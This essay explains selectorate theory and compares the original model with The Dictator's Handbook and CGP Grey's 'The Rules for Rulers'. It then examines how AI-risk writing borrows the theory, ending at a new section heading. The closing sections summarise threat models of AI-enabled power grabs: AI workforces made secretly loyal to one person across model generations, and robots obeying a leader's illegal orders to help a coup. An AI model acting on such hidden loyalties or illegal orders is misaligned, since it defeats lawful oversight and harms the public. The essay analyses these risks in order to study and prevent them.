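# Selectorate theory in AI-risk writing: what was borrowed and what was misread

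## What selectorate theory says

Selectorate theory is a political-science account of how leaders stay in office. It assumes that every leader, elected or not, depends on some group of supporters and governs to keep them. The size of that group largely explains whether a country gets schools and honest courts or bribes and monopolies. The theory bears on AI because many writers on AI risk hold that rulers treat people well because they need them, and fear that AI will end the need. *How AI Fires Democracy* (2026), a blog essay, puts the premise most plainly when it says that modern states gave citizens votes and welfare because they needed soldiers and workers. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, names the large-scale automation of labor, together with rising inequality, as the greatest threat to democracies. *On Selectorate Theory and the Narrowing Window*, a post on the Effective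 Altruism Forum, cites selectorate theory for the prediction that political systems will favor smaller groups as AI reduces the number of people a winning coalition requires. Whether the theory supports any of this depends on what it means by "need", which has a fairly exact sense because the theory is formal.

Four political scientists, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, developed the theory in a series of articles and then at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They wanted to explain why, under many political systems, leaders who produce poverty and misery keep their jobs much longer than leaders who make their countries richer, a pattern described in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001).

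Their explanation leaves out the leader's character. *Building Blocks of Politics*, a long summary of the book on the forum LessWrong, opens with the case of Leopold II. Bueno de Mesquita read the summary before it was published. As king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, Leopold helped to widen the suffrage, gave workers the right to strike and restricted child labor. In the Congo, which he ruled for much of the same period, his mercenary force extracted rubber through forced labor and mutilation, and millions of people died. The theory focuses on whom he had to satisfy, which was a broad public in Belgium and a small band of armed henchmen in the Congo. The case illustrates the idea well but proves little, because Belgium and the Congo differed in many other ways.

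### The people in the model

The theory sorts everyone in a country into groups that sit inside one another. The outermost group is the residents, whose number is N. Inside it is the selectorate (S): everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader and some chance of joining the winning coalition. Residents outside the selectorate are the disenfranchised. Inside the selectorate is the winning coalition (W), the members whose support the leader must keep to stay in office against a rival. S and W stand both for the groups and for their sizes. Two individuals complete the cast, the leader and a challenger who wants her job. (The four authors call the leader "she" and the challenger "he", which makes the argument easier to follow.)

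*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) defines the selectorate as the people who have the qualities their country's institutions require both for choosing the leadership and for receiving the private benefits it hands out. These qualities differ from country to country, and may be citizenship and age, noble birth, military rank or membership of the ruling party. Belonging to the selectorate gives a person a chance of joining the winning coalition. That chance may be tiny, but in democracies it can reach about one half.

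The winning coalition need not include everybody who likes the leader, and its members need not be an elite. In a dictatorship they often are, but in a democracy most of them are ordinary voters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues put Bill Clinton's 1992 coalition at about 43 percent of the electorate, or perhaps only as many of his supporters as he needed to just pass George Bush's 38 percent. Electoral rules can make the coalition much smaller. In a parliamentary system with two parties and single-member districts, a prime minister needs half of the legislators, each of whom needs half of the voters in a district, so a quarter of the voters is enough.

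A person is in the winning coalition, W, if the leader would lose office to a rival without enough people like that person. The definition doesn't refer to work, so a miner is not in W just because his labor fills the treasury, and neither is a soldier just because the country could not fight without him. The AI arguments usually start from a broader idea of whom a leader needs.

### One round of the game

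*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes a single round of the model, which is an infinitely repeated game. Each round begins with a leader, a challenger and a fixed amount of revenue, R.

The leader moves first, naming the people in her coalition and announcing how much she will spend on goods for the whole country and how much she will give each coalition member. She keeps whatever she does not spend. The challenger then names his coalition and makes a rival offer from the same budget. All members of the selectorate then choose between the two at the same time. The winner carries out the plan he or she announced. The loser leaves the game permanently, and a new challenger enters in the next round.

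A leader loses office only if fewer than W members of her coalition choose her and at least W members of the challenger's coalition choose him. Political scientists call this a constructive vote of no confidence, because removing the incumbent requires a replacement with a coalition behind him. Suppose W is 10 and the leader has exactly 10 supporters. The challenger can fill nine places with outsiders, who currently get no special benefits and have every reason to join him. He still needs one of the leader's supporters, and that person's choice decides the contest.

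In selectorate theory, affinity is a small personal liking that has nothing to do with policy, based for example on friendship or a shared ideology. The leader builds her coalition from the W people with the strongest affinity for her. The challenger tries to win over the member with the weakest affinity for her by offering to spend all the available resources. The leader responds by making that supporter's place just valuable enough for him to stay, and keeps the rest for herself.

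In this equilibrium of the basic model, the leader always keeps office. The theory's famous claims about who survives in power depend on a further step, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe as speculation. They suggest that a leader who has more money left after paying her supporters should find it easier to survive a crisis.

### Why small coalitions get private goods and large ones get public goods

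The leader can reward people with private goods or public goods. Private goods go only to members of the winning coalition, and include monopolies that the state grants to friends, kickbacks, protection from prosecution and permission to be corrupt. Public goods, such as national defense, the rule of law, public health and education, reach everyone in the country. Real policies mix the two. A defense contract protects the whole population and enriches the contractor, and how much it enriches him depends on whether the government opened the contract to bids or gave it to a crony. The 2002 article takes another example from the political scientist Robert Bates. Many African governments bought crops from all farmers at artificially low prices, then gave cheap loans, seed and fertilizer to the farmers they wanted to favor. Higher prices would have helped every producer, whereas the subsidies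 could go to supporters alone.

The choice between private and public goods depends on how many supporters a leader needs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000, which she can either divide among her supporters or spend on a public good worth $20 to every person in society. If she needs 10 supporters, she can give each of them $100, which they would much prefer to the public good. If she needs 100, each would get only $10, so they would prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to them.

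A leader can also provide a mix of private and public goods, and a slightly richer but still simplified example shows how that mix shifts. Each coalition member values the leader's rewards at √g + √x, where g is the amount of private goods the member receives and x is the number of units of a public good. The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less value than the one before. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) uses the same functions in its model. A unit of the public good costs p = 100, however many people enjoy it, and the budget is R = 1,100.

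Giving every member one more unit of private goods costs W, because the leader has to hand it over W times. In effect the size of the coalition is the price of private goods, while the price of public goods stays at 100. The leader does best for her coalition when the last dollar she spends on either kind buys the same gain, which happens when

1/(p√x) = 1/(W√g).

Together with the budget, px + Wg = R, this means that the share of the budget that goes to public goods is W/(W + p). The next table gives the results for three coalition sizes.

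| Coalition size (W) | Spending on public goods | Units of the public good (x) | Private goods per member (g) | Value to a member | Value to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 11 | 1 |
| 100 | 550 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

With 10 supporters, the leader spends one eleventh of the budget on public goods and gives each supporter 100 units. With 1,000 supporters, ten elevenths go to public goods and each supporter privately receives a tenth of a unit. Outsiders are more than three times as well off under the large coalition (last column), although the leader cares no more about them than before. They benefit because the cheapest way to please a thousand supporters also pleases everybody else. Even the leader with 10 supporters buys some public goods, so the theory predicts fewer of them in a dictatorship rather than none.

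The example leaves out the challenger, the future and the selectorate, and it has the leader spend everything. In the full model, the calculation describes the challenger's best offer in a single round. The incumbent splits her spending by the same rule but does not need to spend as much. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that as W grows, public goods make up a larger share of the spending and the leader must spend more in total.

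Both effects reverse once W exceeds half of the selectorate. Suppose the selectorate has 100 members and a challenger needs 60 supporters. The leader is safe if she holds 41, because the challenger can then find at most 59. If the requirement rises to 80, she needs only 21. A very demanding rule for replacing a leader therefore shrinks the group she has to please and pushes her back toward private goods. Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow believe such systems are rare and concentrate on the ordinary case, but even inside the model a larger W is not always better for the public.

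### The loyalty norm

S has barely mattered so far, but it helps explain why any supporter would turn down the challenger. The challenger can promise to spend the whole budget, while the incumbent keeps some of it back, so the challenger's offer is better for a single round.

Nobody can hold a challenger to his promises once he takes office. He will accept help from anyone while seeking power, then rebuild his coalition from the people he prefers. A supporter who defects to him gets one large payment and then, quite possibly, only the public goods that everyone gets. The incumbent has already chosen her coalition, so her promise of future rewards is believable. The loyalty norm is the tendency of coalition members to stay loyal when the winning coalition (W) is small relative to the selectorate (S), because a rival would probably leave them out. "Norm" is perhaps a poor word for this, since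 the loyalty doesn't come from a sense of duty. If a new leader will need 10 people and has 20 to choose from, a defector has an even chance of being chosen. If he has 10,000 to choose from, the chance is one in a thousand.

A small W strengthens loyalty in two ways: it lowers a supporter's chance of a place in the next coalition, and it increases the loss from being left out. In the worked example, a person who drops out of a coalition of 10 falls from 11 to 1, while one who drops out of a coalition of 1,000 falls only from 3.5 to 3.2. Patience strengthens loyalty too. The more weight supporters give to the future, the more they value the incumbent's believable promise and the less she has to pay them now, which leads the 2002 article to conclude that patience is not a virtue.

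*Political Life Cycles*, a January 2026 article by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, gives two examples of leaders who discarded people who had helped them to power. Kim Jong-Un ousted his uncle, Jang Song-thaek, about a year after consolidating his rule. Of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet, two were gone by the end of 1959, and Castro replaced four more in 1960. In the original theory, a new leader learns at once who his friends are. In the article, he learns this gradually, which fits Castro's case better. This change also implies that a new ruler's supporters have more to fear than an established ruler's.

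Accounts of the theory differ in how they use the term "loyalty norm". *Building Blocks of Politics* uses it for the ratio W/S itself, so a low number means strong loyalty. The 2002 article mistakenly describes W/S in one place as the risk of exclusion, though the rest of the article makes clear that it is the chance of inclusion.

### Where familiar regimes fit

Selectorate theory holds that two numbers, W and S, capture much of what distinguishes one political system from another, though they leave out detail. They describe four familiar types of regime as follows.

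| Regime | Selectorate (S) | Winning coalition (W) | Loyalty norm | Rewards lean toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | Small | Small | Weak | Private goods |
| Military junta | Small | Small | Weak | Private goods |
| One-party state with sham elections | Large | Small | Strong | Private goods |
| Democracy | Large | Large | Weak | Public goods |

Monarchies and juntas both have a small winning coalition drawn from a small selectorate, which people enter by birth in a monarchy and by rank in a junta. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues recount that when Richard I of England died in 1199, only 197 barons and the pope had a say in which of three candidates took the throne. With so few people to draw on, a king cannot easily replace a disloyal baron, and because the barons know this, they can ask for a lot. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Afghanistan after the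 American intervention, where Hamid Karzai's interim government had to keep the support of a few tribal leaders from a small pool. A leader in this position does little for public welfare but must still give supporters large rewards.

Sham elections affect the leader's supporters more than the voters. In the Soviet Union, nearly every citizen had some chance, however small, of rising to political prominence, so the selectorate was close to the entire electorate, while the coalition that kept the leader in power was small. The party leadership could easily replace any coalition member who caused trouble. Saddam Hussein's Iraq also had universal suffrage, but he relied on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen from Tikrit to stay in office. Although voters in such elections cannot remove the ruler, the elections help him by showing insiders that almost anyone could replace them.

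The Soviet Union is also somewhat difficult for the theory to explain. A reader who had lived there commented under *Building Blocks of Politics* that the country had free health care, free higher education and good public transport, and did not seem to fit anywhere in the scheme. A defender of the theory can reply that governments with small coalitions provide some public goods too, as the worked example allows. The objection still has some force, because that reply would fit almost any country unless someone first states what level of public goods would count against the theory.

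Democracies have large winning coalitions, but the authors do not define democracy that way. They expect a free press, civil liberties and the rule of law to result from a large W and a large S. Both numbers are matters of degree, so two democracies can differ in W. In many Indian constituencies, they argue, a local patron can deliver a whole block of votes, so a party leader needs to satisfy the patron and can neglect the voters behind him. Mayor Daley's Chicago worked in a similar way. The winning coalition in such places is enormous on paper, but in practice it is a modest number of people who control other people's votes.

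### What the model takes as given

Selectorate theory rests mainly on two assumptions, the first of which is about motives. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, leaders want first to gain and keep power and then, once it is secure, to control as much revenue as they can. Leaders need not be wicked to put survival first, because even a reformer must hold office before she can reform anything. But in the basic model, a leader does not care for its own sake whether citizens do well or badly, so if she spends on public goods, it is because her coalition values them.

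The other is that institutions, such as electoral law, party rules or the customs of a royal court, fix W and S before the game begins. No player in the basic model can change either number. The formal results describe how a leader will behave with a small coalition and with a large one, but they don't explain what makes a coalition grow or shrink.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take a first step in that direction by asking which institutions each group would choose. Leaders would choose a small W and a large S. People outside the coalition would choose a large W, because they receive only public goods. Coalition members' preferences depend on the coalition's size. When it is very small, they resist expansion because it dilutes their private rewards. Past a certain size, they welcome expansion because it weakens the loyalty norm and makes the leader work harder for them. Bueno de Mesquita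 and colleagues see this as one reason a king and his court may at first agree to keep the court small but fall out once it has grown. Knowing each group's preferences doesn't tell us which group gets its way, however. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith went further in 2008 by adding the threat of revolution to the model.

Several other assumptions serve mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. All members of the selectorate have the same tastes and count equally toward a winning coalition, and all coalition members receive the same private reward. A general and a corporal would therefore count equally if both were in the selectorate, as would a media owner and a single subscriber. In a discussion of this point in response to *Building Blocks of Politics*, its author granted that a campaign donor matters far more than any single voter and that the theory has no good way to represent this. Revenue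 is also a fixed sum, though in later versions it depends partly on how hard citizens work and partly on free resources, such as oil income, that don't depend on their work.

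## How a popular book and a video changed the theory

Two popular works brought selectorate theory to people outside political science. In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith retold the theory they had built with Siverson and Morrow as stories and tips for rulers, without the mathematics. CGP Grey, who makes explanatory YouTube videos, released a 20-minute video adaptation of the book, "The Rules for Rulers", in October 2016. The book keeps most of the theory's structure. Grey's video leaves out the selectorate, uses a looser idea of whom a ruler needs, and gives citizens' productivity a much bigger role than the theory does. Each of these changes brings the theory closer to the AI arguments.

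### The book

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith rename the theory's groups. They call the selectorate the interchangeables and the winning coalition the essentials. They also add a group between these two, the influentials, whose support really counts in the choice of a leader. In the United States, the interchangeables are the voters, and the essentials are the smallest number of voters who can put one candidate ahead. Louis XIV's essentials were a handful of courtiers, military officers and senior civil servants. Without them, a rival could have replaced him. Farnam Street (2017), a website that summarizes books, lists a few board members and senior managers as a company's essentials.

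The influentials play little part in the theory. The formal model has no such group, and Bueno de Mesquita set the influentials aside when he and Smith presented the book at Harvard (transcribed in Growth Lab's *#DevTalks*, 2022).

The new names are easy to remember, and "interchangeable" conveys why a ruler likes a large selectorate. "Essential" is less helpful, because in ordinary English a nurse or a power-station engineer is essential even if she has no influence over who rules, and only that influence matters in the model. Theodore McLauchlin of the University of Montreal, who reviewed the book for *International Journal* in 2012, called it a "serviceable introduction" but complained that it never properly defines the winning coalition or the selectorate. Samuel Brittan of the *Financial Times* found it confusing that the terms sometimes change from one part of the book to another.

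*The Dictator's Handbook* also changed what the theory means by democracy. According to a blog summary of the book, a dictatorship has very few essentials drawn from a very large number of interchangeables, while a democracy has very large numbers of both. In the academic work, democracies were expected to have large coalitions but were not defined by them. The popular version makes part of that expectation true by definition. Under it, India is automatically less democratic because patrons there deliver blocks of votes, but the interesting question is whether small coalitions and weak democratic institutions actually occur together.

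The best-known part of the book is its list of rules for rulers:

1. Keep the winning coalition as small as possible.
2. Keep the selectorate as large as possible.
3. Control the flow of revenue.
4. Pay key supporters just enough to keep them loyal.
5. Don't take money from supporters to make the people's lives better.

The authors intend the rules to apply to any organization. Porter & Company's *Holding On To Power* introduces an extract that applies the theory to Hewlett-Packard and its former chief executive, Carly Fiorina.

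A leader in the basic model would like a small winning coalition (W) and a large selectorate (S) but cannot change either, so the first two rules turn a preference into advice. The fifth rule also omits a condition, since in the model it applies only when the coalition is small. For a leader with a thousand supporters, helping the public and paying her supporters are largely the same thing.

The same logic applies to taxes. SuperSummary, a study-guide publisher, reports the book's claim that taxes are much higher where the essentials are few, because the leader taxes the interchangeables heavily and passes the money to her supporters. When the coalition is large, many taxpayers are people she has to please, so heavy taxes would lose her the support that the money is meant to buy.

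Oil or other natural wealth changes the calculation because it gives a ruler money without taxpayers. As Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explained at Harvard, a government with a small coalition provides some public goods because people need them to be productive, and their output funds the leader and her coalition. When such a government discovers a natural resource, it needs that output less and provides fewer public goods. A government with a large enough coalition cannot cut back, because its supporters would throw it out, so it spends the windfall on more public goods. In their account, the resource curse therefore depends on how large the coalition is when the money arrives.

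Loans have a similar effect to oil. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared a leader who can borrow with someone who takes a credit card to a nightclub and will probably be gone when the bill comes. A leader who can no longer pay her supporters has to revive the economy, which means rooting out corruption and letting people talk to each other, both of which are dangerous for her. Debt relief removes that pressure, so they would give a government money only after it has reformed, never in return for a promise to do so.

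A leader who expects a revolt can try to crush it or buy it off. Freedom of assembly makes it easier for people to protest, so a leader with a small coalition has good reason to restrict it. But under some conditions she does better to enlarge her coalition and provide more public goods. The authors' standard example is Jerry Rawlings in Ghana. On this account, a ruler may share power even if she cares only about staying in office.

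### What reviewers made of the book

Some reviewers objected to the book's view of human nature. Ed Howker, in *The Guardian*, noted that the authors assume all politicians act rationally. He said their cynicism made him flinch more than once, though he was glad to have the evidence. Michael Moynihan, in *The Wall Street Journal*, thought many of the points were common sense and the book's huge scope had led to some small factual errors. Brittan found the book most illuminating on dictatorships in the developing world and on highly imperfect democracies such as Russia or Iran. This matters here because many AI arguments concern rich democracies, where he thought the book had less to offer.

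José Morales-Arilla, a postdoctoral researcher in politics who moderated the Harvard discussion, admired the book but raised two difficulties, one of which was that the theory describes what happens at each coalition size but explains much less about how coalitions grow. The authors largely conceded this, saying that for 25 years they had studied "a very static theory" and were now trying to add change to it.

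He also thought the theory left little room for leaders who choose to open up a political system. The authors replied that leaders have a good deal of discretion, especially with small coalitions, but very rarely do anything that would make them lose their jobs. When an audience member later asked why some leaders do leave office, one of the authors described the work of a master's student who had doubted that leaders are so keen on power. Among hundreds of democratic leaders, the student found only four who left office without obvious pressure, and two of those went on to other powerful jobs. The result depends heavily on the definition of pressure, since a leader who would probably have lost the next election counted as pushed out. It suggests that voluntary departures are rare, but it doesn't cover leaders who give up some power while staying in office.

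### The video

Grey talked about making the video in episode 40 of *Cortex*, the podcast he hosts with Myke Hurley. He had been working on a script about the faults of the American system of government when he came across *The Dictator's Handbook*, which drew together ideas he had been collecting for years. He said the script was harder to write than the one for "Humans Need Not Apply", his earlier video about automation. His early drafts ran to 15,000 words, and the final script was about 3,000. He cut almost all of the American material, keeping one paragraph on how politicians in a democracy reduce the number of voters they need by changing the voting system, redrawing district boundaries or complicating the way parties choose candidates.

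The video reached far more people than a political science book could expect to. Hurley put it at two million views when they recorded the episode, which Podpedia's *Cortex No. 40* dates to October 28, 2016. An undated library blurb for Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *The Dictator's Handbook* gives more than three million. The publisher now uses the video adaptation to sell the book, and its blurb for the second edition, published in April 2022, gives more than fifteen million views.

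In the video, Grey speaks as an experienced adviser teaching an apprentice ruler. Laughing Squid's *Three Basic Rules For Rulers* lists his rules as getting key supporters on your side, controlling the treasure, and minimizing key supporters. Grey calls these supporters "keys to power".

Grey's keys include more people than the winning coalition does. In the video, which is transcribed at length in the blog post *The Rules For Rulers* (2019), he introduces the keys as the people who make the necessary things happen, since a king cannot build roads, enforce laws or defend his country alone. By that standard, an engineer who builds the roads is a key even if he could do nothing to help a rival take the throne. Grey also links keys to their skills in his third rule, where he tells the ruler to get rid of a key whose skills are no longer required. In selectorate theory, skills have no direct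 bearing on who belongs to the winning coalition.

When Grey turns to democracies, the keys become blocs of voters, such as the elderly, homeowners and business owners. A bloc that doesn't vote gets nothing however large it is, as he says of young people. This is much closer to the theory, because these people matter for their votes rather than their work. So in one part of the video "keys" means people whose work the ruler needs, and in another it means people whose backing he needs. The difference is easy to miss because a general is both. It matters for anyone whose work a machine could do but whose vote still counts.

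Even Grey's blocs differ somewhat from those in the academic work, where a local leader controls each bloc's votes. As Bueno de Mesquita explained at Harvard, a government rewards such a group with what economists call club goods, which everyone in the group can enjoy and outsiders cannot. Grey's blocs have no local leader and are large groups with common interests that a politician can reward together.

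Grey also adds a chain of command. Each key has rivals and must spend part of his reward on holding his position, so the ruler's problem repeats at every level below. In the basic model, coalition members have no followers. The blogger objects that many social relationships are networks of equals and that most people are not constantly trying to rise. This is a fair criticism of the video but barely weakens the formal theory, which doesn't include the chain. The blogger also points out that voters often support politicians who do little for them materially. Pack, in *Three Rules for Rulers*, similarly warns against taking the rules too literally, because people have motives other than money and force. This objection applies to all three versions, though the formal model partly accounts for it through affinity, the supporters' personal liking for a leader.

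The table compares the three versions.

| Idea | 2003 model | *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011) | "The Rules for Rulers" (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters the ruler must keep | Winning coalition (W): support needed against a rival | Keeps W, as "essentials" | Keeps W in part, as "keys", and adds people whose work the ruler needs |
| Pool of possible supporters | Selectorate (S) | Keeps S, as "interchangeables", and adds "influentials" | Drops S |
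| Why supporters stay loyal | Rewards, and the risk that a rival would leave them out | Keeps both, and stresses fear of replacement | Keeps rewards, drops the effect of a large S |
| Choice of W and S | Institutions fix both in the basic model | Adds advice to shrink W and enlarge S | Keeps only the advice to shrink W |
| Main reason for public goods | A large W makes private goods expensive | Keeps this, and adds that people must be able to produce | Adds that productive citizens bring in more money, and makes this the main reason |
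| Supporters' own followers | None | No formal role | Adds a chain of rulers and keys |
| Form | Equations and statistical tests | Drops most of the mathematics, adds stories and rules | Drops the mathematics, adds a speech to an apprentice |

### The missing rule about a large selectorate

Grey's rules do not include enlarging the pool from which a ruler draws supporters. He left this part of the theory out on purpose. In the podcast he explained that a ruler may have a few keys who are easy to replace or many who are hard to replace, and that this affects how freely the ruler can act. He called this "one idea too many" and said he could see the moment when he lost people whenever he tried to explain it.

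Grey thought the idea mattered most for companies. In his view, a chief executive who can replace board members does much as he likes, while one who cannot is a puppet. His example was Steve Jobs, who supposedly agreed to return to Apple only if he could fill the board with his own people, although Grey admitted that he had never checked the story. The example is close to the book's second rule, but Jobs's advantage in the story is the power to dismiss directors, whereas in selectorate theory the advantage comes from the number of people who could take a supporter's place.

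The book and the model also differ slightly in emphasis. In SuperSummary's account of the book, leaders keep their essentials loyal through fear of replacement, and can pay them less when there are many possible substitutes. In the model, a supporter mainly worries that a rival would leave him out, which explains why he would refuse a challenger who offers more money. Both explanations depend on S, and the video includes neither.

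Grey leaves out S, the selectorate, so he has to explain a ruler's security by the number of keys alone. He says that the more keys a ruler has, the shorter the reign on average. At Harvard, Bueno de Mesquita said that a leader's prospects are best when the *ratio* of the coalition to the selectorate is small, because a defector then runs a high risk of exclusion and has a lot to lose. Suppose a ruler cuts her coalition from 100 people to 10, and the selectorate also shrinks from 10,000 to 50. She has obeyed Grey's third rule, but a supporter who defects now has a one in five chance of a place in the rival's coalition, up from one in a hundred. A place in a small coalition is also worth more, which gives him a reason to be careful. Whether the ruler is safer depends on both effects, and Grey's rule leaves out the first.

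Omitting S, the size of the selectorate, also removes one of the theory's better explanations. Without S, Grey cannot distinguish a military junta from a one-party state, or explain what a dictator gains from holding an election that he cannot lose.

### Productive citizens and gold mines

Grey explains good government mainly in terms of money. A dictator takes a large share of what poor citizens produce, while elected leaders take a smaller share from citizens who produce more because they are educated and free. If citizens produce 100 under a dictator who takes 60 percent, and 300 under an elected government that takes 30 percent, the dictator gets 60 and the elected government gets 90. Grey says this is why democracies build universities, hospitals and roads.

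Countries that get most of their wealth from oil or minerals are at the other extreme. Grey argues that the worst dictatorships tend to have gold, oil, diamonds or something similar, because "a gold mine can run with dying slaves" and still make the ruler rich. The ruler then has little financial reason to keep people healthy or educated.

This section of the video partly answers one of the blogger's objections. Early on, Grey tells the ruler that treasure spent on citizens can't be spent on buying loyalty. The blogger replies that a country's wealth isn't fixed, since spending it well creates more. Grey makes the same point when he reaches democracies, but he doesn't go back and correct his advice to dictators.

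Productivity alone cannot explain why a dictator doesn't provide schools and freedoms, because if they raise a government's income from 60 to 90, he should want them too. Selectorate theory explains it by saying that a small coalition would rather have private goods, and that free, well-connected citizens can organize against the ruler. Grey explains it through revolt. He describes the harshest dictatorships and the most developed democracies as stable, with a valley of revolution between them. On that picture, a dictator who starts to educate and connect his people has to cross the valley before he gets the extra income.

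Much of the link between wealth and how rulers treat people was already in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's account. They too hold that natural wealth lets a ruler with few supporters neglect the population, and that a ruler who is short of money may have to liberalize to get the economy moving. They also accept that governments provide public goods partly to keep people productive, but at Harvard they used this to explain why rulers with small coalitions provide any public goods at all. For large coalitions, their main explanation is still that private goods become too expensive when a leader has to give them to so many people. Grey takes their reason why dictators provide a minimum of public goods and uses it as the main reason why democracies provide so many.

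The change alters what the theory predicts if citizens stop being productive. In Grey's version, leaders would lose their main reason to treat citizens well. In the original theory, an elected leader would have less revenue but would still need millions of votes, and public goods would still be the cheapest way to win them.

Bueno de Mesquita's own figures only partly support Grey's productivity claim. He reported that countries with large coalitions have higher incomes per person, but that coalition size has no significant effect on the rate of growth. It does affect how much growth varies. Growth is steadier under large coalitions, while under small ones some leaders preside over booms and others over disasters. A dictator may therefore do very well for a time by making his citizens productive, as Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors acknowledge in the case of China under Deng Xiaoping.

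Grey and the authors also disagree about how safe established democracies are. Grey says that if a stable democracy becomes very poor, or finds a resource worth far more than what its citizens produce, a small group has a better chance of seizing power. A coup becomes worth the risk once the wealth it would capture no longer depends on the citizens. The authors think a democracy can get past this danger. They argue that coalition members do well when the coalition is tiny, worse as it grows and their private rewards shrink, and better again once it is large. Beyond a certain size, members gain more by widening the coalition than by helping to shrink it.

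By the authors' estimates, no country past that point has ever had a successful coup or revolution, and a new chapter in the second edition of *The Dictator's Handbook* argues that democracy is not fragile. The estimates depend on how the authors measure coalitions, and the past record doesn't prove that such a country can never have a successful coup or revolution. Still, the authors expect a windfall there to bring more public goods, whereas Grey would expect a greater risk of a coup.

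## Where the borrowed ideas appear in AI-risk writing

AI-risk writers rely on selectorate theory less than the similarity of some conclusions would suggest. Several share Grey's view that rulers look after citizens because citizens are productive, but they support it mainly with research on oil states and other work on how states depend on their people. Writers who do use selectorate theory usually use it to support a single sentence.

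An AI argument can be linked to selectorate theory in four ways, some stronger than others. The writer may cite the theory or one of its texts directly, or quote somebody else who cites it. Shared vocabulary, such as a phrase from Grey's video, is weaker evidence of a link, because people pick up phrases without knowing where they come from. Finally, a writer may reach a similar conclusion from other sources, in which case a flaw in the theory does not weaken the argument.

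### Dictators who no longer need supporters

The clearest direct citation, which concerns dictators, is in MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total amount of AI thinking is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total, so research should speed up enormously once the two are about equal. To show what this would mean for politics, they imagine history since 1925 running ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy takes 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

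They then survey the problems that such a decade would bring. One is extreme concentration of power, which in the worst case could leave a single country, company or person with almost all the power in the world. They first consider what happens if machines replace soldiers and officials. At present, they write, even dictators need "a coalition of supporters" to run the state and prevent uprisings, and these supporters can desert or overthrow a leader who disappoints them. They cite *The Logic of Political Survival* in a note to this sentence. They add that a dictator would no longer need the coalition if AI that obeyed him could perform the key functions of the state. He could build an army and a police force of drones and robots that followed every order and put down any uprising.

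The citation supports what MacAskill and Moorhouse say about dictators today. Their claims about AI are their own extension, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that institutions fix the size of the coalition. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe the coalition a little differently. In their account, a ruler's supporters matter both for the work they do and for their power to desert, whereas in selectorate theory only the power to desert matters.

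They use the idea again when they discuss lock-in, in which a regime or group fixes its values for a very long time. Leaders with automated armies and bureaucracies could rely on a much smaller coalition and keep the same values. They could also keep their AI supporters permanently loyal by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal model and regularly replacing the AI workforce with fresh copies. These AIs would need neither the rewards nor the fear of exclusion that keep supporters loyal in selectorate theory.

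Some of the other routes to concentrated power that they describe don't involve supporters, so those arguments don't depend on selectorate theory. If wages shrink to a small part of the economy, most income will go to the owners of capital and land, who are already a much smaller group. A country with a small lead could also pull far ahead if growth kept accelerating. In their toy example, two economies follow the same curve, e^(t²), but one is a unit of time ahead. The ratio between them is e^(2t+1), so the leading economy is about 20 times as large as the other at time 1 and about 150 times at time 2.

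For more on how power might become concentrated, they refer readers to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. *AI-Enabled Coups* also begins from the observation that even dictators rely on others. An army needs soldiers, a government needs civil servants and an economy needs workers, and this spreads power through society. This group is much wider than a winning coalition and closer to Grey's "keys" in the sense of people whose work the ruler needs.

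"AI-Enabled Coups" focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning and cyberattack. If such systems were as efficient as the human brain, AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies by 2030. One danger is that an AI workforce could be loyal to a single person. In one scenario, the military buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots then carry out some of his illegal orders, including some that could help him stage a coup.

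The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell his AI workforce to make the next generation of systems loyal to him, and each generation would pass this loyalty on until secretly loyal systems reached the military. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons or plan a takeover. They might not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

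Once in power, the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped him. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect new rulers to discard some early supporters, but those rulers have to replace them with other people, while the ruler in Forethought's account could use machines. Strikes would not stop him either, because AI could do the strikers' work. The three researchers therefore want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. In effect, they want to prevent AI from reducing the number of people whose cooperation a would-be ruler needs.

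The Effective Altruism Forum post mentioned earlier uses selectorate theory by name to predict that politics will favor smaller groups as AI shrinks the winning coalition. Its author expects this shift to accelerate because AI depends on centralized, vulnerable infrastructure, and people with a stake in it will race to secure their positions before the vulnerability becomes critical. The infrastructure could then become a focus of global conflict, leaving less time for collective action than forecasts of AI capabilities alone suggest.

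Only the link between a smaller coalition and narrower rewards comes from the theory. The theory does not predict that AI will shrink the coalition, and it does not address a race to secure positions or infrastructure as a target. The author offers the post as a warning and admits having no solution, so it would be unfair to expect a full argument. Still, a reader new to the theory would probably think it makes predictions about AI.

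### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

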